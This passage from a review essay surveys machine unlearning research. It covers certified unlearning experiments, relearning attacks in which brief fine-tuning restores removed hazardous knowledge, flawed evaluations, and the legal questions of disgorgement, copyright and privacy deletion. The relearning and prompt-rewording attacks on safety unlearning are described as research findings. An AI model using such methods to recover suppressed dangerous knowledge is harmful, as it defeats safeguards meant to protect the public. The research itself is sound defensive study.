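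The researchers tested the method on two image classifiers, one with about 4,000 parameters that read handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 that sorted small photographs into ten classes. In each case they removed a random 10% of the training data. The unlearning steps cut the photograph model's accuracy almost to zero, but it recovered during fine-tuning and overtook a model being retrained after about one epoch (a pass through the data). It reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50%, the highest target they report, in 23 epochs, compared with 30. The advantage shrinks as the target rises, and the researchers accept that retraining may be best for a developer with enough computing power.

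They also attached a small trainable network to a much larger one, ResNet-18, which others had trained on public photographs. They applied unlearning only to the small network and left ResNet-18 unchanged. On a dataset with 100 classes, this method reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34 epochs. Training with differential privacy from the start never passed 20% in 50 epochs, even with a much looser guarantee.

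Other researchers have reported problems with the method. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a rival approach, criticizes the method for requiring developers to tune several settings together for each dataset and model. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tested it on a small vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

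Their explanation is that every parameter receives noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the scaled gradient stays the same length. With the same noise on each parameter, going from 20,000 parameters to a billion makes the noise about 224 times as long, and at some point it overwhelms the gradient.

Dolgova and Stich also argue that the guarantee is so strong that a procedure meeting it can't both produce an accurate model and take far fewer steps than retraining. The guarantee holds for any starting point, including random parameters. If the procedure could turn a trained model into a good unlearned one in far fewer steps than retraining takes, it would also have to turn random parameters into a nearly equally good model in the same number of steps, which would be a faster way to retrain. The argument needs some assumptions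 about how long retraining takes, but it fits the modest savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured.

Dolgova and Stich's remedy is to add noise to one block of parameters at a time and to replace the worst-case distance between the two starting points with an estimate of the actual distance. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on the same two image datasets. However, the certificate now holds only if the estimate is right.

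Guarantees of forgetting in language models were an open problem when the 2024 survey appeared, and another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (January 2026), still listed them as unsolved. Koloskova and colleagues removed one obstacle by showing that a proof need not depend on the shape of the loss function. They did not test a language model, and they list large parameter counts as a limitation of their method. Even a perfect certificate would guarantee only that the model resembles one retrained without the text, and the retrained model may still recite that text.

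A developer can instead try to limit the output directly. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, train a language model until the tokens of a forgotten text no longer stand out from their most likely alternatives. If 20 of the 25 tokens in a passage each have a probability of at most one half, the chance of producing the whole passage is below one in a million. This bound applies when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely token, as in the completion test, could still recite the passage if each token remained slightly more likely than its alternatives. Even with sampling, the bound shows only that the text is suppressed, not that its influence on the model is gone.

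### Whether forgetting lasts

Most unlearning methods for language models come with no certificate, so developers have to rely on tests. One of the most revealing is relearning, in which researchers train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which unlearning reduced a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Further training on five examples from the retain set, which were not supposed to contain the forgotten material, raised the score to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy.

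Fine-tuning on harmless data can also restore forgotten answers, which is a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Researchers disagree about which harmless data is responsible. An earlier benchmark suggested it was text on related topics, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure mattered more. Training on questions about different people brought answers back when the questions were phrased like the forgotten ones, while training on differently phrased text about the same people did not.

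Any model can learn the forgotten material if trained on it again, so recovery proves little without a retrained model for comparison. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison with Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on TOFU's invented authors. When trained on the forget set after unlearning by gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or training to say "I don't know", the model quickly recovered what it had lost. The retrained model resisted relearning better than all of these, and better than the paper's own new method. This is good evidence that the ordinary methods had not removed all of the forgotten material.

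Newer methods have not solved the problem. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness in one TOFU test, but a single epoch of training on the forget set hurt its results. In *Less is More* (2026), further training on a fifth of the forget data partly restored a small Llama model's answers. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal signals on unwanted text, held up best in that paper. But RMU failed after five examples in the case that Feng and colleagues cite, so a method's ranking evidently depends on the data and the test.

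*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where they produce equal forgetting, since a method that produces less forgetting also leaves less to recover. In this comparison, the paper's proposed addition to an existing method still reduced relearning on both datasets tested.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that models trained on the same data in different orders diverged within a few unlearning steps. A method that ignores the order therefore cannot guarantee a match with retraining for every model. Certified methods avoid this problem by adding enough noise to hide the model's history, which is also why they damage the model so much. The experiments also showed a "recency effect", in which unlearning appeared slower when the model had learned the material last. This suggests that late examples are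 harder to remove, a question Liu's essay had left open.

### Whether the tests measure forgetting

Some of these relearning results may be misleading, because the retraining used to test for leftover knowledge can itself teach the model to answer the questions. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions they had held back. Phi-1.5 could not have learned about those authors earlier, so the questions must share patterns that help with guessing. Accuracy gains after relearning from TOFU's retain set can therefore be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

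Prompts can also supply answers themselves. Feng and colleagues showed that an optimized prompt raised a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though the model had not undergone any unlearning. They conclude that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. The ordinary methods still fall short of retraining in the TOFU comparison, because the retrained model had the same chance to pick up patterns and recovered more slowly.

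Multiple-choice tests have a cruder weakness. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), changing the position of the correct answers raised one method's unlearning score from 76 to 100, although the model's knowledge had not changed. The unlearned model tended to choose option A whatever the question, so it appeared to retain more knowledge when A was often correct and to have forgotten everything when the correct answers moved to D.

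Large models rarely have a retrained version to compare with, and outside auditors can't make one because, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* notes, they have no access to the training data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes current tests as proxies that do not verify removal. Researchers can still check these proxies on small models, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) did for 12 measures of forgetting. It used versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers knew either had or lacked the tested knowledge. A good measure should distinguish between the two. It should also stay steady when the parameters are stored less precisely to save memory, and should not show knowledge returning faster than in a model that never had it.

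In October 2026, *Open-MMUnlearning* applied similar checks to 13 measures for a model that handles both images and text. Measures that compare the wording of the model's answers with that of the correct answers did well, though they may miss a fact the model expresses in different words. Min-K%++, a form of membership inference, had the lowest overall score.

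## Legal and policy analysis: can unlearning serve copyright and safety?

US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model because of the data used to train it, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In an example given by Sijia Liu and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called for the destruction of a weight-loss app from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, because the underlying model contained health information collected illegally from children. Liu and colleagues describe unlearning as a "viable alternative to complete disgorgement", since a company could remove the effect of the illegal data and keep the rest of the model.

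They also describe unlearning as a tool for alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. The usual method relies on human judgments of good and bad answers. Good answers are expensive because companies often have to pay people for them. Unlearning needs only bad answers, which users report for free and testers can provoke.

Ken Liu was more doubtful about copyright. He wrote in his essay that resolving violations might require exact unlearning, and he called approximate unlearning "certainly insufficient and likely unnecessary". He considered it insufficient because it has no guarantees and attackers might undo it. It may be unnecessary because training on a publisher's articles could count as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The model's developer would then only have to stop the model from reciting the articles, and could try to do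 so with prompts, filters and further training. "Certainly" is too strong, since a court might be satisfied with a reasonable effort, and Liu says he is not a legal expert.

Besides payment and periodic retraining, Liu suggests that companies could avoid training on disputed material. A company would keep the publisher's articles in a separate database, where the model would look up relevant passages when someone asked a question. The company could then satisfy a deletion request by deleting a record. Liu cites research in which such a system predicted text almost as well as a model trained on everything. But quotations and paraphrases of the articles would still enter the training set, and an attacker might find it easier to extract an article that the system has just placed in the prompt. Some of what a model learns, such as how to write concisely, may not be something it can look up.

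For safety, Liu thinks unlearning adapts better than a content filter but requires more resources. He thinks developers should compare it with their other defenses on adaptability and resources instead of dismissing it for lack of proof. His possible targets include napalm recipes, deception, and "power-seeking tendencies". Developers are far from being able to write down a forget set for the last two.

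### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Cooper and colleagues, including Ken Liu and Koyejo, argue that the word "unlearning" now covers two different goals, removing data's influence from a model and suppressing certain outputs. Most methods for generative AI only suppress outputs, which they think arguably has nothing to do with unlearning. They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

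Suppressing information in a model's output does not replace removing it. If a law requires a company to take a woman's data out of a model's training set, the company probably can't comply by filtering out her name, however well the filter works.

Removal does not guarantee suppression. If a company deletes every page that contains a woman's phone number and retrains, the new model can still generate numbers in the same format, possibly including hers. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. Engineers could remove every copyrighted picture of him they can find, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes might remain. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal of harmless knowledge. Deciding how much to remove takes judgment, so two careful teams could end up with different "gold standards"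 for the same request.

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose the company has retrained the model without the woman's medical records, but the training set still includes people similar to her. A user enters her age, address and other public facts, and the model correctly infers her health status. Deleting her records could not have prevented this, because the model combined general patterns with information from the prompt. A user can also paste the forgotten material into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

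Cooper and colleagues also distinguish a model's outputs from what people do with them, because someone can use an innocent answer to cause harm. This problem applies to every safeguard on a model, so it is more a reason not to oversell unlearning than a reason not to use it.

The last mismatch is that unlearning has side effects. At a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, experts warned that unlearning information about bioweapons could make a model worse at science in general, and perhaps even at writing essays. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held the meeting, and Ken Liu and Cooper attended. Gray and Smith (2025) summarize it in *Technologist Roundtable*.

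### Mickey Mouse and the problem of causation

CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, shows that removing training data can fail to prevent an output. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so Cooper and colleagues treat it like a model retrained without them. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", it still drew a recognizable one, because its training data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) got SpongeBob SquarePants from a CommonCanvas model in the same way.

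These are a few chosen pictures, so they show only that the failure can happen. Ken Liu's retraining experiment better indicates how often it happens, at least for text. Models still completed 40% of memorized passages after the team had deleted every exact copy. Both results weaken his essay's suggestion that exact unlearning might be enough for copyright. It would resolve a complaint about the training, but not one about what the model produces.

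Filters are also difficult to design because US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression, a test nobody can reduce to a formula. A filter that catches one drawing of Mickey may miss another, while a broader one will also block parodies, which the law often permits, and other cartoon mice. The filter also needs some representation of Mickey to check against, so even if a company could remove him from the model, it would have to keep him elsewhere in the system.

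Cooper and colleagues also reject one use of unlearning as evidence in court. An artist who sues over a generated picture has to prove copying, and independent creation is a defense. The company might therefore retrain its model without the artist's work and show that the new model still produces the picture. They call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect" because other images in the training set may copy the artist's work or derive from it, so the new model's picture may still derive from that work indirectly.

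The artist could try the reverse and show that the model stops producing the picture when the work is removed from its training data. The researchers find this somewhat more convincing but still flawed, because two models trained on the same data can give different answers to the same prompt. A company or an artist could reduce this problem by training many models with and without the work and comparing how often the picture appears, but that would multiply the already enormous cost of training and would not help with the derivative copies.

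In its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asks for the destruction of models and training sets that incorporate its work, a much blunter remedy than unlearning. In April 2025 a federal judge let the main copyright claims proceed but did not rule on remedies. Cooper and colleagues advise judges who consider unlearning as a remedy to weigh its limits and its effects on unrelated material.

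### Deletion orders and privacy law

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy and legal compliance the "most viable application" among the safety-related uses of unlearning, because a privacy request concerns specific, identifiable data, whereas a safety request concerns an ability. The comparison is right, but the data are often less identifiable than it suggests. Cooper and colleagues ask what a company should do when someone wants pictures of herself removed. She may appear in family photographs with people who have made no such request, or in the background of a stranger's snapshot. Tools for finding these pictures also make mistakes.

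*Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, examines how unlearning would fit existing privacy law. They think unlearning could serve as a partial remedy alongside others, especially where destroying a whole model would seem out of proportion to the violation, such as when one person's data among billions of training examples is unlawful.

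The argument for destroying a model is that it deprives the company of what it gained from the data. The FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete both the pictures it had kept unlawfully and the facial recognition models it had built on them. If a company could instead unlearn the pictures, and did so imperfectly, its models might keep some of the accuracy they had gained from them. Hutson and colleagues worry that companies would then have less reason to collect data lawfully. The same objection applies to the proposal by Sijia Liu and colleagues, who consider the harm of losing a good model but not the deterrent effect of that loss.

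A person can also demand that a company correct false information, but making a model forget a wrong birthdate does not teach it the right one. Someone who withdraws consent may want proof that the model no longer uses their data. Hutson and colleagues, citing Liu's essay, say companies cannot always provide it.

They also cite Liu's proposal to collect deletion requests and satisfy them together at the next retraining, but they doubt that current law allows a long wait. The General Data Protection Regulation requires erasure "without undue delay", and California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. A company that retrains once a year would miss these deadlines for most requests. Liu's proposal therefore depends on a change in the rules or a generous reading of them, and he did suggest that policymakers set workable deadlines.

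Experts at the 2025 roundtable raised a more practical objection to periodic retraining. As a family of models matures, its developer may update existing models more often instead of training new ones from scratch, leaving fewer chances to remove data on request. Developers may also hesitate to delete large amounts of data if doing so might make the new model worse. Periodic retraining was probably the most attractive of Liu's alternatives in 2024 because it promised exact unlearning at little extra cost, but it now looks less dependable.

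The researchers at the roundtable agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning. Most relied on filters to keep unwanted material from reaching users. Search engine cases offer some legal precedent for this approach. Cooper and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain results from searches in member states, but not necessarily to delete them from its underlying storage. But a court could well treat a model's developer differently, because the developer chose to train on the data, while a search engine points to pages that other people publish.

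Hutson and colleagues report that data protection authorities have given no definitive guidance on how completely a model must forget. They think a regulator might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, but they expect less patience with a company whose model still outputs someone's home address after a supposed deletion. They advise using exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and filters that need less computation for everyday protection. Exact or certified unlearning is hard to apply to a large language model, because nobody has produced a working certificate for one and exact unlearning requires retraining or having planned for deletion from the start.

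### Dangerous knowledge from harmless lessons

A developer could decide to remove everything a model knows about making toxic molecules. Some of this knowledge is easy to identify, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and removing it would barely affect ordinary users. But Cooper and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. To prevent this by removing knowledge, the developer would have to remove high school chemistry too, which would make the model useless to students and their teachers.

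A formula alone is not enough to make a weapon, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, and how much a model helps depends on what its user already knows. Someone who found a recipe elsewhere might need only an explanation of one ordinary reaction, which a model could still provide after unlearning every dangerous recipe.

Barez and colleagues describe the same problem as a difference between knowledge and capabilities. Developers can sometimes trace a fact to particular documents, but a capability comes from combining many facts and skills. A model that has unlearned one way of breaking into computers might work it out again from basic programming knowledge. They add that removing dangerous knowledge could also make a model less safe, because a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes.

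For these reasons, unlearning cannot guarantee safety, but it may still reduce risk. How much it does so depends on how much work a model has to do to rebuild what it lost, and on how many would-be attackers could guide it through that process. Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Barez and colleagues measured this. A safeguard that stopped most amateurs but no experts would still be worth having, as long as nobody assumed it stopped everyone.

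Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start. This is especially useful for models whose parameters anyone can download because, as Cooper and colleagues note, such a model cannot enforce an output filter on its own, and whoever runs it has to add one. But a model that never trained on the dangerous material may still be able to work it out from school chemistry.

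### Whether Koyejo's two papers conflict

Koyejo co-wrote both the hopeful survey and the skeptical paper by Cooper and colleagues. The survey's final revision and the skeptical paper's first release both came in December 2024, so the dates do not suggest that he changed his mind, though he may have. Stephen Casper, another author of the survey, contributed to the critical paper by Barez and colleagues a month later.

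The two works agree on a good deal. Sijia Liu and colleagues warn that attackers can recover supposedly forgotten information and that the data responsible for an output is often hard to find. For example, a model that reveals the plot of a Harry Potter book may have learned it from the book or from fans discussing it online. The works also differ little on alignment. Cooper and colleagues compare suppression to alignment and accept that it can make unsafe outputs less likely.

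The two papers conflict over disgorgement. In their survey, Sijia Liu and colleagues describe unlearning as an existing alternative to disgorgement, but they admit elsewhere that certified unlearning for language models is an open question. Cooper and colleagues argue that methods that cannot guarantee removal would probably not satisfy a law that requires it. Retraining without the illegal data would satisfy such a law, but most of the survey is about ways to avoid retraining. Cooper and colleagues have the stronger argument, partly because the survey's own account of the methods supports it.

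The papers also make different forecasts: Sijia Liu and colleagues hope that unlearning will become a "pivotal element" in managing language models, whereas Cooper and colleagues think major technical improvement is unlikely soon. A researcher could agree with both by treating the survey as a research agenda and the later paper as advice to people who must make decisions before the research is finished. But the survey's sentence about disgorgement does not fit this interpretation, because it reads like advice.

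### Guarantees about outputs

Cooper and colleagues conclude that policymakers should expect reasonable efforts, not perfect results. They suspect that people often care more about a model's outputs than about what is in its parameters. Alkhatib and colleagues go further and propose redefining unlearning around outputs. They think a person should prefer a model that trained on her data but comes with a guarantee that it will not reveal private facts about her over one that never trained on her data but might reveal such facts.

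Their definition scores each answer and sets $a = 1$ if the score reaches a chosen threshold and $a = 0$ otherwise. An unlearned model has to satisfy

$$\Pr_r[a=1] \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_f[a=0] \ge \beta,$$

where $r$ refers to questions about what the model should keep and $f$ to questions about what it should forget. Suppose the score measures whether an answer is correct, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$. The model must then be right at least 95% of the time on the first kind of question and wrong at least 99% of the time on the second. A developer can estimate both figures from a sample of test questions and attach a statistical guarantee. No retrained model is necessary, and the developer may use any mixture of training and filtering to get there.

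Alkhatib and colleagues offer evidence against the retraining baseline. They retrained an image classifier without its forget set, and its accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell from 84% to 33%. But when the classifier listed plausible labels for each picture instead of giving a single best guess, the list included the correct label more than 90% of the time, so by their definition the retrained model had forgotten very little.

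The definition works well for facts, because a developer wants right answers about some things and wrong ones about others. It works poorly for toxic language, because the developer wants harmless answers to every question, but the definition applies the same score to both sets of questions and requires opposite results. Alkhatib and colleagues list toxicity among the harms the definition covers, so they would need a separate score for each set.

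They also answer three objections. One is that privacy law regulates the use of data and not just outputs, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it. They largely concede this and leave what remains in the parameters to a separate line of research, so their proposal cannot replace removal for someone who never agreed to the use of her data. Another is that somebody has to choose the score in advance. They count this as an advantage because it forces the developer to state which harm the guarantee covers.

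The remaining objection, which is more serious for safety, is that the guarantee assumes people's questions will resemble the test questions, while an attacker will look for ones that don't. Alkhatib and colleagues think statistical methods for changing conditions can handle this, but those methods need some assumption about how the questions will change. A publisher worried about ordinary readers getting its articles for free could reasonably rely on a 1% limit, but the limit protects less against someone who keeps rewording a request for nerve agent instructions until it works.
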